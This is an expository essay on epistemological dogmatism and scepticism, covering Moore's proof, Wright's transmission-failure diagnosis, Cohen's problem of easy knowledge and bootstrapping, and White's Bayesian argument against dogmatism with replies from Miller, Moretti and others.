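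Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that a sceptical argument from closure threatens your justification only for beliefs that you take to be incompatible with the sceptical scenario. If the scenario is that someone recently put your brain in a vat, many of your beliefs about the world before then are untouched, and you can use them to argue that it did not happen. The sceptic does better with what Thorpe calls Lifelong Envatment, in which you have always been a brain in a vat and nothing else exists. That scenario is incompatible with nearly everything you believe about the world. Because it contains no hands, "I have hands" entails that it is false, even without adding the word "handless" to its description. But this rules out only a universe that contains nothing but a brain and its vat, and leaves open that you are in a vat in a crowded laboratory.

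## Whether the deduction gives a new reason

Closure of justification does not settle where a person's justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis comes from. Suppose she has never considered the hypothesis. She looks down, concludes that she has hands, and works out that she is therefore not a BIV. Either her reasoning has just given her a justification for rejecting it, or she had one already and the reasoning added nothing.

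Reasoning often does provide new justification. If a timetable justifies you in believing that the last train leaves at 10.40, you can infer that it leaves before midnight, which you may have had no idea of before. Here justification *transmits* from premise to conclusion. *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'* (McBride 2017) discusses a definition of Wright's, on which an argument transmits justification if someone who has justification for the premises, and recognises that the argument is valid, thereby acquires justification for the conclusion, "perhaps for the first time". Wright speaks of "warrant", but almost everyone in this debate uses that word for some kind of epistemic justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant*.

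Transmission can fail even when closure holds. In the zebra case, closure of justification held, but your justification for rejecting the possibility that the animal was a painted mule did not come from looking at it.

### Wright's diagnosis of Moore's proof

In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright argues that Moore's proof fails to transmit warrant. Moore concluded that external things exist, which is different from concluding that one is not a brain in a vat, since a vat is also an external thing. Wright's diagnosis applies to arguments for either conclusion.

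What ordinary evidence supports depends on background information. Suppose a bright light outside your bedroom window wakes you. Whether it is evidence of a setting full moon or of a car's headlights may depend on what you know about the lunar cycle and the position of your room. Wright's conservative thinks the experience as of a hand is similar. It supports "Here is a hand" if you may take for granted that there is a material world which the senses broadly reveal. If you had reason to believe that you were a BIV, the same experience would instead be evidence that the computer was running the part of its program that produces the illusion of a raised hand. So, on this view, Moore has evidence for his premise only if he already has warrant for his conclusion.

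The proof cannot strengthen that warrant either. Moore's warrant for the premise can be no stronger than his warrant for the background it depends on, so inferring the background from the premise gives him no more warrant for the background than he already had.

This diagnosis leads to scepticism only if perception is the only source of warrant for the background assumptions. Wright appeals instead to an entitlement that nobody has to earn.

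Wright supports the diagnosis with parallel cases. A scientist shines a bright light on a nocturnal lizard and sees brown and black stripes. She concludes that this kind of lizard is striped, and therefore that it does not rapidly *become* striped under bright light. The last step is valid, but nobody would think that shining the light was a way to find this out. When Jones leaps howling from the dentist's chair, you can conclude that the drill hurt him and so that he was not faking. But if you knew nothing else about him, it would be irrational to treat his howling as grounds for betting that he was not faking.

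Wright argues that if you could appreciate such evidence without prior warrant for the conclusion, the inference could give you that warrant. So he thinks nobody should be a dogmatist about lizards or dentists. Pryor can agree, because his principle covers only perceptually basic propositions. The dispute is about whether seeing a hand differs from these cases.

Wright doubts that Pryor's dogmatism can cover propositions like "Here is a hand". Wright reasons that if an experience itself represents P, then P can be false only if you are misperceiving. But you can perceive competently and still mistake a good fake for a hand, or a white wall in red light for a red wall. Dogmatism would then apply only to propositions like "Here is something that looks like a hand". A version of Moore's proof would survive, because something that looks like a hand is still a material object, but you would need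 independent warrant to conclude that it is a hand.

The point about the wall is doubtful. If a white wall looks red to you, we would naturally say that you are misperceiving its colour, even if your eyes are working properly. The fake hand is more troublesome, because Pryor is unsure whether "There is a hand" is basic. Colours are therefore the fairest test of his view.

### The red table

Stewart Cohen's problem of easy knowledge begins with the plausible principle that a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable. The principle makes it hard to see how you could start to gain knowledge, because you would apparently have to use your senses to learn that they were reliable. Dogmatists about perceptual knowledge reject the principle, and so allow what Cohen calls *basic knowledge*, which comes from a source that you do not yet know to be reliable.

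Suppose, then, that a father is looking at a table in a shop with his son, who asks whether it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. The father could reason as follows:

1. The table looks red.
2. So it is red.
3. So it is not white with red lights shining on it.

If he can know by sight that the table is red without knowing anything about the lighting, and if deduction extends knowledge, then he now knows that there is no trick with the lights. Yet he has not checked them, and the table would have looked exactly the same if there were a trick.

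Cohen finds the father's answer unsatisfactory even when the son isn't worried about the lights, which suggests that the answer does more wrong than beg the question against a worried son. In Cohen's revised case, which McBride (2017) explains in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, the son accepts that his father knows the table is not white under red lights, and is merely curious how he knows. The father gives the same answer as before. The same problem arises with testimony. In McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, someone believes a claim because Danny made it, then infers from the claim that Danny told the truth, but this inference can't check whether he did.

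Cohen objects that dogmatism lets the father do without the other information he would have in a real shop, such as that shops seldom light white furniture to look red. A dogmatist might try being a conservative about red lights and a dogmatist about vats, and Wright allows that this combination is coherent. But if your experience can justify you in believing that the table is red only when you have independent justification for believing that there are no red lights, and your belief about the table rests on that justification, then your belief is not immediately justified. Pryor would have to give up beliefs about colour, which are among his best examples of immediate justification.

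### Bootstrapping

Cohen's problem has a second form, in which a person infers from a faculty's own outputs that it is reliable. Suppose you look at a hundred coloured cards. The first looks red, so you conclude that it is red, and you note that your eyes got it right. You do the same for the others. Your colour vision now has a perfect record, and you infer that it is reliable, although you never compared a card with a colour chart or asked anyone else.

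Each step looks acceptable to a dogmatist. Experience justifies your belief about the card, you know by introspection how the card looked, and the final step is ordinary induction. Cohen argues that the problem arises for any theory that allows basic justification, and that it takes essentially the same form for reliabilists.

Wright thinks dogmatists have an effective answer here, which he credits to Pryor. A sample supports a generalisation only if any counterexamples had a good chance of turning up in it. None could turn up in your record of the cards, because you judged each card's colour by how it looked. So the record supports no conclusion about your eyesight, even if every belief in it is justified.

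This deals with the hundred cards, but it makes the single table look worse. Looking at the table could not have revealed red lights, any more than looking at the cards could have revealed faulty colour vision. Dogmatists can reply that the rule about samples governs induction, whereas the father's argument is a deduction. That is true, but it would be surprising if a test that was worthless when repeated a hundred times were a good one when carried out once. (Whether the table's looking red can even *raise* the probability that there are no red lights is a question for the theory of probability.)

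In *Easy Knowledge*, Markie (2005) offers different solutions to both forms of Cohen's problem. He keeps basic knowledge, does not restrict closure, and questions whether the bootstrapping case is possible as Cohen describes it. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) explains why the general problem is hard to dismiss. Using a method to certify itself seems deeply problematic, but if the method is legitimate, it is not obvious why you shouldn't use it for this too. Part of the answer may be that a good method can be useless for some questions. An honest witness is a good source about the accident she saw, but you learn little by asking her whether she is honest, since a liar would also say yes.

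### Three ways to treat a potential underminer

In a long note to his 2000 paper, Pryor describes the general situation. You have justification for believing P. There is also an underminer, a hypothesis that would defeat your justification for P if you got evidence for it, and your only reasons for rejecting it presuppose P. In one of his examples, P is that your friend will meet you in New York tomorrow, as she promised. The underminer is that she will be in Los Angeles because someone has kidnapped her and is holding her hostage. There are three accounts of such cases:

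- *No support.* You are justified in believing P, but your particular grounds for P do not let you use it to justify rejecting the underminer. Other grounds might have. If God had told you that P, you could perhaps have drawn the inference, but you can't draw it if you have only seen that P.
- *Presupposition.* Your justification for P presupposes that the underminer is false, so you need an independent reason to reject it before you can be justified in believing P.
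- *Support with vulnerability.* Your justification for P also justifies you in rejecting the underminer. But if you acquired any evidence for the underminer, it would defeat your justification for P or help to defeat it.

Pryor thinks that each account is right about some cases. Presupposition is Wright's account of Moore's proof, and a demand like SPJ's is correct wherever presupposition is. Pryor argues over the paper as a whole that presupposition is wrong about perception and the sceptic's hypotheses. He is inclined to think that these are cases of support with vulnerability, so that seeing your hands justifies you in believing that you are not a BIV. He says he will have to defend this elsewhere.

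His other commitments give him reason to hold that perceptual beliefs can support rejecting the demon hypothesis while remaining vulnerable to it. He has granted the sceptic that any justification for rejecting the hypothesis rests partly on perception. If perceptual beliefs could not support rejecting it, he would have to withdraw that concession, deny closure or accept scepticism. His view avoids all three, but it also makes the father's reasoning about the table seem legitimate.

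Pryor could say that there is no support in the red-lights case, and that there is support in the vat case but it is vulnerable. He would then have to explain the difference. He would also still have to explain how the father is justified in believing that there are no red lights, since closure requires this too.

Pryor also asks where the deduction should start. He believes that if you are reflective enough, your experience justifies you in believing both that there is a hand and that you *see* a hand, and that neither belief rests on the other. This would help with dreaming, since you can have hands while you dream but can't be seeing them. It would also make the knowledge seem even easier to get, since a single glance would support the claim that your eyes were working.

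### An argument that cannot persuade a doubter

In *What's wrong with Moore's argument?* (2004), Pryor tries to explain why Moore's proof sounds so bad if nothing is wrong with its structure. He answers that an argument can justify its conclusion even if it can't persuade someone who doubts that conclusion.

Suppose you read in the newspaper that a bridge has reopened, and you tell a friend who is convinced that the paper makes everything up. The report justifies you in believing that the bridge is open, but you can't reasonably expect it to persuade your friend, because his distrust of the paper prevents him from accepting your evidence. On Pryor's view, a person who suspects that there is no external world is in a similar position with Moore's premise. Her doubt keeps her from rationally relying on her experience, whether or not the doubt is reasonable, and we dislike Moore's proof because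 we imagine him addressing her. But Pryor thinks that in "the happy case", where you have no such doubts and no reason for them, your justification for the premise makes Moore's conclusion more credible for you, and you can rationally endorse this in your reasoning.

Wright objects that this mistakes what sceptics doubt. A sceptic says only that we have no adequate reason to believe in a material world. She does not believe that there isn't one, and she may be open-minded about it. According to dogmatism, being open-minded about a sceptical hypothesis doesn't remove the support that experience gives. If so, Moore's proof should give an open-minded person a reason to believe its conclusion, but Wright thinks it plainly doesn't.

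A dogmatist can say that suspending judgement also gets in the way, even if it isn't evidence of anything. It is incoherent to believe that you have hands while treating it as an open question whether you are a handless brain. Leite describes a careful dogmatist who takes this line. On this dogmatist's account, the person who is supposed to benefit from the proof considers whether a demon is deceiving her, but starts with no attitude to the question, not even suspension of judgement or equal confidence either way. This meets Wright's objection, but hardly anyone who wants an answer to the question is in that state. It also does not help with Cohen's changed case, where neither father nor son has any doubts about the table and the father's answer still sounds empty.

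Wright supports the point about open-mindedness with the example of a drug trial. Half the participants take a pill that inverts their colour experience, and the other half take a placebo. You are taking part but don't know which group you are in, and a wall looks red to you. You should be neutral about whether your colour vision is working, and you clearly shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. But someone with no information about her colour vision should apparently be neutral too, and according to dogmatism she may trust her eyes. Wright asks what you have lost by joining the trial, if trusting your eyes never required any warrant for thinking that they work.

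The dogmatist should answer that you have gained a reason for suspicion without losing anything, since half the people in your position are seeing the wrong colours. This reason is an undercutting defeater even though the evidence is evenly balanced. Pryor can give this answer, since he says that positive evidence for a sceptical hypothesis has to be ruled out. Wright's conservative explains the case more tidily by saying that everyone needs warrant for thinking that their eyes work, and that the trial takes yours away.

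### Keeping the reason but forbidding the inference

Leite thinks that Moore's reasoning goes wrong even for a person with no doubts, although he grants that her experience immediately justifies her in believing that she has hands. He asks us to imagine an ideal thinker who begins with no beliefs about the world. She consciously takes her experience as her ground for believing that she has hands, and only afterwards infers that no demon is deceiving her. So just before she forms the belief about her hands, her position is this: "If a demon were deceiving me, my experience would be no guide to whether I have hands. I have no opinion about whether one is deceiving me, but I have hands."

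She is like the man who expects ibuprofen to cure his headache but has no opinion about whether ibuprofen ever relieves pain. On Leite's view, she does not hold her belief about her hands responsibly, so neither that belief nor anything she infers from it is doxastically justified. To reason acceptably, she would already need a justified belief that no demon is deceiving her.

Her *propositional* justification is unaffected. Leite allows the dogmatist to say that experience justifies her in believing that she has hands, and that she thereby has justification for believing that no demon is deceiving her. She has this justification even if she never goes through the argument, so Leite finds it odd to say that the inference transmits it. Silins (2005) similarly objects in *Transmission Failure Failure* that one argument for the usual view of such cases neglects the distinction between having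 a justification and believing something on the basis of it. If they are right, our discomfort with Moore's proof may be about how a person reasons, in which case it is not evidence for conservatism about what justifies what.

Wright uses a similar imagined conversation for the opposite purpose. Someone says he believes P because it looks that way to him and he has no reason to think his eyes are defective. When asked whether he therefore thinks it reasonable to trust one's eyes when one has no such reason, he replies that he doesn't need a view about that. His reply sounds irresponsible. But Wright argues that, according to dogmatism, the facts the speaker cites are enough for him to have warrant, so being able to claim those facts should be enough for him to claim warrant. Since it isn't, Wright concludes that something is wrong with dogmatism.

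A dogmatist can again distinguish having a justification from being able to defend it. Wright anticipates this, and replies that dogmatism then has little to offer anyone who wants to know what we are in a position to *claim*. But dogmatists don't have to be as stubborn as the man in the conversation. If someone asks them whether it is reasonable to trust one's eyes unless there is evidence against them, they can say yes and give the case for dogmatism.

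The main drawback of Leite's view is that accepting it means giving up an old ambition in epistemology. Leite rejects the intuitive idea that if our beliefs about the world are justified, an ideal thinker should be able to start without any of them and reason her way to them, one acceptable step at a time. He thinks the justification for a reflective adult's belief that no demon is deceiving her can depend on her other beliefs about the world, while they in turn require that belief. Many people will find this uncomfortably close to circular. And because Leite ties justification to reliability, a dogmatist who adopted his whole view would have to give up Pryor's sympathetic verdict on the BIV.

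### Deciding what to believe and settling a question

McBride defends dogmatism by building on Martin Davies's distinction between two uses of an argument. One is to decide what to believe. If you notice that your beliefs entail Q, you should accept Q or reconsider the beliefs. The other is to settle whether Q is true. Here you treat Q as an open question and suppose that it is, or may well be, false. You can then use only evidence that still supports Q under that supposition.

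The father's argument meets the standard for deciding what to believe. Since he believes that the table is red, he should also believe that it is not a white table under red lights. But the argument cannot settle whether there are red lights, because once he supposes that there may well be, he can't rely on the table's looking red. When his son asks how he knows, the son wants to hear how he settled that question, which the father doesn't explain by showing how his beliefs fit together.

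McBride thinks that this is incomplete, because it treats the vat just like the lights. "The table is red, so I am not a BIV being deceived about its colour" cannot settle anything either, yet he and Cohen find it less objectionable than the argument about the lights. It might seem that the difference is between doubting everything one sees and doubting one table. McBride gives two examples to show that it is something else:

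- Suppose that vats sometimes betray themselves, for instance by the ticker tape that Pryor imagines. You could then get evidence about whether you were in a vat of that kind by seeing whether such a sign appears. Inferring that you are not in one from the colour of a table now seems as bad as the father's argument, although the hypothesis threatens all your perceptual beliefs.
- Suppose that nobody can get any other evidence about the lights in the shop. Then the father's argument seems no worse than the argument about the vat.

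McBride proposes that what matters is whether better evidence is available. We expect people to settle questions properly when they can, and we criticise the father because he could have looked at the lamps. Nobody can make a comparable check for a perfectly running vat, so we are more willing to accept that deciding well what to believe is enough for knowledge. In his *Interim Review* (2017), McBride concludes that dogmatism has an answer to the problem of easy knowledge, whatever else may be wrong with it.

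The proposal explains why the vat case feels different from the lamp case, but it oddly implies that an argument can get better because nobody can check its conclusion. If someone sealed the shop so that the father could never find out about the lights, we would naturally say that he didn't know whether they were red. McBride answers that the alternative is a local scepticism, since, given closure, if the father doesn't know that the table is not white under red lights, he doesn't know that it is red. But that may be the right conclusion about so strange a shop, and a sceptic will add that we are all in the father's position with respect to vats.

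### Does Wright escape the problem?

In *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*, McBride argues that Wright, like dogmatists, has to explain what is wrong with an argument that transmits justification. Wright may seem to avoid this problem because, on his view, Moore's argument transmits none.

His argument depends on a difficulty that Wright calls the leaching problem and credits to Stephen Schiffer. According to Wright, we have no evidence that there is a material world, only an entitlement to accept that there is. But if justified belief is closed under known entailment, nobody can be justified in believing that she has hands unless she is also justified in *believing* that there is a material world. The lack of evidence for the conclusion would then leach into the premise, leaving it unjustified. Wright replies that closure holds only for warrant in a broad sense, which includes both evidence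 and entitlement. Closure in this sense is satisfied because you have evidence that you have hands and an entitlement to accept that there is a material world.

McBride then considers what happens when you go through Moore's reasoning. You begin with an unearned entitlement to accept the conclusion. Perception gives you evidence for the premise, and the premise entails the conclusion, so you seem to gain evidence for the conclusion. The reasoning isn't circular, because you needed an entitlement to begin with and you gain evidence. If so, Wright also has to explain why the reasoning sounds so bad. McBride adds, more tentatively, that Wright can't borrow Davies's explanation. On the view Wright held in 1985, the existence of a material world is not open to rational doubt, so nobody can suppose it false in order to settle the question.

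Evidence probably cannot be acquired this easily. Suppose you are entitled, without any evidence, to trust a fuel gauge that nobody has tested. It reads "E", so you conclude that the tank is empty, and therefore that the gauge is not wrongly reading "E". If McBride's reasoning were correct, you would now have evidence that the reading is correct, although you have checked nothing. Wright can say that evidence you get only by relying on an assumption is not evidence for that assumption, however you became entitled to make it. McBride considers a principle of this kind and calls it implausible, but the gauge example makes it look correct. Wright can therefore still explain what is wrong with Moore's proof better than the dogmatist can. But he has to accept that a person can have excellent evidence that she has two hands and no evidence that there is a material world.

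## The probability argument against dogmatism

When the table in the furniture shop looks red to the father, this makes it less likely that there are no red lights. If he could find out about the lights by looking at the table, its looking red should make this more likely. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives simple odds for such a case. Before you look, the table is as likely to be red as white, the light is twice as likely to be white as red, and neither colour depends on the other. When the table looks red, you can rule out only a white table in white light. So the probability that the light is white falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the probability that the table is *not* a white one under red light falls from 5/6 to 3/4.

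White argues that much the same happens when you look at your hands. If he is right, dogmatism conflicts with the standard theory of how evidence should change people's confidence.

### Credence and conditionalisation

That theory is Bayesianism, which represents how confident a person is in a proposition by a number between 0 and 1, called a credence. A credence of 1 means certainty that the proposition is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false. Rational credences have to obey the laws of probability. So if you are 0.7 confident that it will rain, you should be 0.3 confident that it won't, and you should never be more confident in a proposition than in something it entails.

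Bayesians also have a rule for learning. Your credence in H *given* E is the share of your credence in E that also goes to H:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(H and E) / Pr(E).

According to conditionalisation, when you learn E and nothing else, your new credence in H should equal your old credence in H given E. For example, you may think your train is probably on time, but probably late if there is snow on the line. If you then learn only that there is snow, you should think the train is probably late.

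White assumes that how much justification you have for a proposition at least roughly matches how confident you ought to be of it. The credences in his argument are therefore the ones your evidence makes reasonable, whatever credences you actually have.

### White's derivation

Let h be the proposition that you have hands, and e the proposition that you are having an experience as of hands.

1. A BIV by definition has an experience as of hands, so your credence in BIV given e is Pr(BIV) / Pr(e). Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot make the result smaller. So learning e cannot lower your credence in BIV, and cannot raise your credence in not-BIV.
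2. Having hands entails not being a BIV. So after you learn e, you can be no more confident of h than of not-BIV.
3. So your new credence in h can be no higher than your *old* credence in not-BIV:

new Pr(h) ≤ new Pr(not-BIV) ≤ old Pr(not-BIV).

Suppose, for simplicity, that being a brain in a vat is the only way you could have the experience without having hands.

| Possibility | Credence before e | Credence after e |
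|---|---|---|
| Hands, with the experience | 0.60 | 0.984 |
| Hands, without the experience (your eyes are shut, say) | 0.30 | 0 |
| No hands, without the experience | 0.09 | 0 |
| BIV | 0.01 | 0.016 |

Learning e rules out the two middle rows. The other two add up to 0.61, so you divide each by 0.61 to make them total 1. Your credence in having hands rises from 0.90 to 0.984, and your credence in not being a BIV falls from 0.99 to 0.984.

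So White can agree that the experience supports your having hands. It does so only by ruling out the possibility that you have no hands and no experience of them. You still think, as you did before the experience, that having hands and seeing them is sixty times as likely as being a BIV. If you had started with a credence of 0.5 in BIV, and with 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in the other three possibilities, the experience would have *lowered* your credence in having hands, from 0.45 to 0.375.

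Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* separates two conclusions that White draws. One is that justification does not transmit from "I have hands" to "I am not a BIV", because your experience makes the second proposition less likely. This is the failure of closure for probability-raising that the zebra case illustrates. The other conclusion directly challenges dogmatism. If belief requires a credence of, say, 0.95, your experience can justify you in believing that you have hands only if you already had a credence of at least 0.95 in not being a BIV.

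### Fake hands

White illustrates the result with a game. While Jack is asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and follows the instruction on it. The three instructions are to replace Jack's hands with perfect fakes, to leave them alone, and to cut them off without replacing them. Jack knows this when he wakes with his arms under the sheets, so his credence that he does not have fake hands should be 2/3. Then he lifts his arms and seems to see hands. That rules out the third card but leaves the other two equally likely, so his credence that he does not have fake hands should fall to 1/2.

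A dogmatist can treat this case like the drug trial, since Jack's one-in-three chance of waking up with fake hands gives him positive evidence that other people lack.

*Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) sets out another of White's examples, one closer to everyday life. A woman walks past with her hands in her coat pockets. Suppose 94 per cent of people have real hands, 1 per cent have fake ones and 5 per cent have none. If she waves and you see what looks like a hand, the probability that she doesn't have fake hands falls from 99 per cent to about 98.9 per cent, much as in the painted mule case. White challenges the dogmatist to explain why an ordinary look at a hand should have the opposite effect.

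White also gives an argument that uses no numbers. A super-fake-hand is something that looks like a hand but isn't one, and that magically removes any evidence that it is a fake. Suppose Moore is about to raise his arm. If you then see nothing that looks like a hand, you will be justified in believing that he has no super-fake-hand. If you see something that looks like a hand but have some reason to suspect a trick, you will also be justified in believing this, because a super-fake-hand would have left you with no such reason. And if you see something that looks like a hand and have no reason for suspicion, then according to dogmatism you will be justified in believing that it is a hand, and therefore that it isn't a super-fake-hand. So you know in advance that you will be justified in rejecting the super-fake-hand hypothesis in every case. White adds the principle that if you are justified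 in believing that you will be justified in believing P, you are already justified in believing P. If dogmatism is right, then, you are justified in rejecting the hypothesis before you look.

Under conditionalisation, your old credence equals the average of the new credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely you think each one is. In the worked example, you have a 0.61 chance of having an experience as of hands, which would lower your credence in not being a BIV to 0.984, and a 0.39 chance of not having it, which would raise that credence to 1. The average is 0.99, where you started. So only not having the experience could count against the BIV hypothesis.

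### From a limit on confidence to SPJ

The derivation limits how confident you can become of having hands, but it does not settle what makes that confidence reasonable. Whenever experience justifies your belief that this is a hand, you are also justified in believing that a hand is a hand and that you exist. Nobody thinks that these trivial justifications are part of what justifies your belief about the hand. Moretti explains that Silins uses such examples to show that a condition can be necessary for perceptual justification without supporting it. To conclude that perceptual justification is not immediate, White needs the further premise that your justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis is part of what justifies your belief that you have hands.

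Moretti thinks this premise is the most natural explanation of White's inequality. According to the inequality, your confidence that you have hands can never be higher than your earlier confidence that you are not a BIV, and the premise would explain this by making the first depend on the second. But the derivation already explains the inequality. It uses only the facts that a BIV would have your experience and no hands, and the assumption that you update on e. So the premise remains open to dispute.

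This may save the immediacy of perceptual justification, but not Pryor's reply to the sceptic. That reply relied on there being no good reason to accept SPJ unless antecedent justification plays a supporting role, and White's inequality provides one. If you need a high credence in not-BIV before experience can justify any belief about your hands, the sceptic can ask where that credence comes from, whether or not it supports that belief.

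The sceptic has to be careful about what "before" means. If e describes only your latest glance at your hands, your old credence in not-BIV may be high because of everything you have seen and touched until now, which would be no problem for a dogmatist. The sceptic needs e to describe all the experience you have ever had, and the old credence to be the one that would be reasonable before you had any. That credence is much harder to determine than the odds for Jack.

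### Updating on the hands

Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, rejects the assumption that you should update on e alone. Conditionalisation is a rule for adjusting your other credences once one of them has changed. But an experience is not a change in credence, and neither conditionalisation nor the laws of probability determine which credence you should change first in response to it. Someone who thinks that we infer facts about the world from facts about our experience will naturally start with e. A dogmatist thinks that an experience as of hands immediately justifies the belief that there are hands, and so should start with h. Miller concludes that White begs the question by starting with e alone.

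If you become certain of h and conditionalise on it, your credence in BIV falls to 0 and White's limit no longer applies. White anticipates this and objects that you also learn e, since your experience justifies you in believing that you are having it. Miller agrees that you should update on e. But if you update on both e and h, your credence in BIV still falls to 0, because BIV is incompatible with h. The limit does not prevent this, because it applies only when you update on e alone.

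Unfortunately, this makes you certain that you have hands. On the usual definition of conditional credence, if you give a proposition a credence of 1, nothing that you later learn by conditionalising can lower it. Dogmatists think that perceptual justification is defeasible, so they need a rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. Miller recommends one proposed by Richard Jeffrey. Suppose that your credence in B changes to some new value, which need not be 1. Then, for any A:

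new Pr(A) = old Pr(A | B) × new Pr(B) + old Pr(A | not-B) × new Pr(not-B).

When you update by Jeffrey's rule, you keep your credences conditional on B and on not-B, and change only the weight each condition gets. In the worked example, suppose your experience raises your credence in having hands from 0.90 to 0.995. Before you looked, BIV accounted for a tenth of your credence in having no hands. By Jeffrey's rule it still does, so your credence in BIV falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and your credence in not being a BIV rises to 0.9995. If you also become certain of e, you can lack hands only by being a BIV, so BIV gets the whole of the remaining 0.005. That is still only half what it was before, and your new credence in having hands is higher than White's limit of 0.99.

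The calculation doesn't show that you should raise your credence to 0.995, though. Before you looked, you thought that having hands and seeing them was sixty times as likely as being a BIV. Now you think it is 199 times as likely, although a BIV would have had exactly the same experience. To defend this change, the dogmatist can only repeat that your experience presents you with hands and not with a vat. Miller is right that the increase breaks no law of probability, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is reasonable. His reply leaves the dogmatist no better or worse placed against the sceptic than before White's argument, because the dogmatist's position still depends on the case for immediate justification.

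The approach also needs a way to stop Jack from becoming 0.995 confident that his hands are real. Miller says that defeaters affect how much an experience should change your credence in the first place, and that the model doesn't represent this. He mentions David Christensen's complaint that this leaves too much that Bayesians can't explain. Pryor addressed the problem in *Problems for Credulism* (2013), exploring how a person's background evidence could affect what an experience contributes to the model.

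### Experiences and beliefs about experiences

Moretti raises a different objection, that White replaces the experience with a belief about it. On a dogmatist's view, the experience itself justifies you, and its content is that there is a hand. The hypothesis that you are a BIV entails that you are *having* such an experience, but it conflicts with the proposition that there is a hand. So Moretti thinks it would be odd if the experience and the belief about it had the same effect on how likely you should think the hypothesis is.

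Miller replies that nobody can conditionalise on an experience, because every Bayesian model needs a proposition to update on. If Moretti's complaint were right, dogmatism would therefore be incompatible with Bayesianism after all. In Miller's view, White's only mistake is to update on the wrong proposition.

Moretti thinks that noticing your experience can remove the justification it gave you, as in the problem of reflective awareness. Here the reason is that what you can infer from having the experience overrides that justification. Suppose you are facing one of the four walls of a room, chosen at random. Two of the walls are red and two are white, but a hidden red lamp makes one of the white walls look red. You open your eyes and the wall looks red. Three of the four walls would look red, so your credence that yours is red should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and your credence that it isn't the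 white wall under the lamp should fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

He similarly says that Jack gains prima facie justification for believing that his hands are real when he lifts his arms, and loses it when he thinks about the cards. But Jack knew about the cards all along, so the odds more plausibly limited his justification from the moment he opened his eyes, just as red lamps defeat your justification whether or not you think about them.

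Another of Moretti's cases is awkward for Miller. An oracle you know to be almost infallible tells you that the wall will look red to you at noon, and you work out how likely this makes it that the wall is red. At noon the wall looks red. It seems you should be no more confident than you already were, so the experience adds nothing to what you could learn by being told about it. Yet if experience directly raises your credence that the wall is red, as Miller proposes, it should apparently do so at noon. Miller could answer that what you know about the lamp prevents any further increase. To test his view properly, the oracle would have to speak to someone with no information about lamps or anything else that might mislead her, and it is hard to have a firm view about that case.

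### Sticks that look the same length

The seeming principle applies to anything that can seem true, however unlikely. In *Not So Phenomenal!*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio argue that this is a mistake under either updating rule, even if White is wrong about immediacy. They take phenomenal conservatism to imply that when it seems to you that P, and you have no other evidence, the probability of P should rise to above one half.

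Suppose first that you conditionalise on the proposition that it seems to you that P. If it seems to you that there are no seemings, the probability that there are none is zero, because that seeming is itself one. A dogmatist about perception can ignore this case, because nothing could *look* that way. The case of a thing that looks both red and round is harder to ignore. Suppose the experience makes it 0.6 likely that the thing is red and 0.6 likely that it is round, and that these are independent. Then the probability that it is both is only 0.36. With ten independent features, each would have to be more than 0.93 likely for the combination to be more likely than not.

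They also describe two sticks that look exactly the same length to you. In their example, a pair of sticks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching perfectly and a 1 in 100 chance of nearly matching. There is an even chance that your eyes are perfect, and if they are not, a near match has a 1 in 10 chance of looking like a perfect match. With these figures, fewer than 2 in every 100 pairs that look the same length really are. Even someone optimistic about her eyesight should not believe that the sticks match, because near matches are so much more common than perfect ones.

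One might reply that vision never represents things as *exactly* the same length. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio answer that phenomenal conservatives usually present their view as a necessary truth, so it is enough that such an experience is possible. The problem also arises with less precise contents. Suppose that one person in ten is ill, and that nine in ten ill people and one in ten healthy people look ill to you. Then only half of the people who look ill to you are ill. They also think that a phenomenal conservative cannot call the low starting probability a defeater. If whatever makes P improbable counts as a defeater, the principle means only that a seeming makes P probable unless something makes P improbable.

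Jeffrey's rule does not remove the difficulty. In one version, the seeming changes your credence that you are having that seeming, and thereby your credence in P. But suppose something looks a certain shade of red to you, and you can't tell which of five very similar shades it looks. Your credence that it looks the third shade may be well below a half, and then your credence that it *is* the third shade may also be below a half. In the other version, which is Miller's, the seeming changes your credence in P directly. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think this version suits phenomenal conservatism better, since one can require the new credence to be above a half, but they argue that many of the same problems return. For example, if you always become more than 0.5 confident that the sticks match when they look as if they do, you ignore how rare perfect matches are, whichever rule you use to adjust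 your other credences.

This is a good reason to give up the principle in its fully general form, and it also threatens Pryor's claim that *whenever* you have an experience as of P, you have enough prima facie justification to believe P. A dogmatist could add the condition that P must not be wildly improbable to begin with. What an experience justifies would then depend partly on something other than the experience and the absence of ordinary defeaters. That is a real concession, but a much smaller one than White wants. Hands are not rare in the way perfectly matching sticks are, and you can think it not too unlikely that you have hands without being confident that you are not a BIV.

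### Evidence that lowers the probability of what it teaches

In *Probability and Scepticism*, Brian Weatherson (2014) uses the fact behind White's argument to set out a sceptical argument that he traces to Hume. Let E be your evidence and H something that goes beyond it, such as that you have hands. Weatherson considers the conditional "if E, then H", which is false only if E is true and H is false. In the worked example, it is equivalent to "I am not a BIV". The conditional is true whenever E is false, so learning E rules out one way it could have been true and lowers its probability.

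The sceptic then argues that you can't know the conditional a priori, because it could turn out to be false, and that you can't learn it from your evidence, because your evidence makes it less probable. So you don't know it at all. But if you knew H, you could infer the conditional from it, so you don't know H either.

This argument works only if we cannot learn something from evidence that makes it less probable. Weatherson describes apparent exceptions. Bob is looking at the one real barn in a region full of fakes, so he does not know that it is a barn. Aliens then vaporise all the fakes, and the resulting mist slightly clouds his view. Bob now knows that it is a barn, even though this has become slightly less probable on his evidence. But Weatherson denies that Bob *learns* this from the mist. Bob already had good evidence, and vaporising the fakes removed something that kept him from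 knowing. The conditional is different, because no evidence ever raised its probability.

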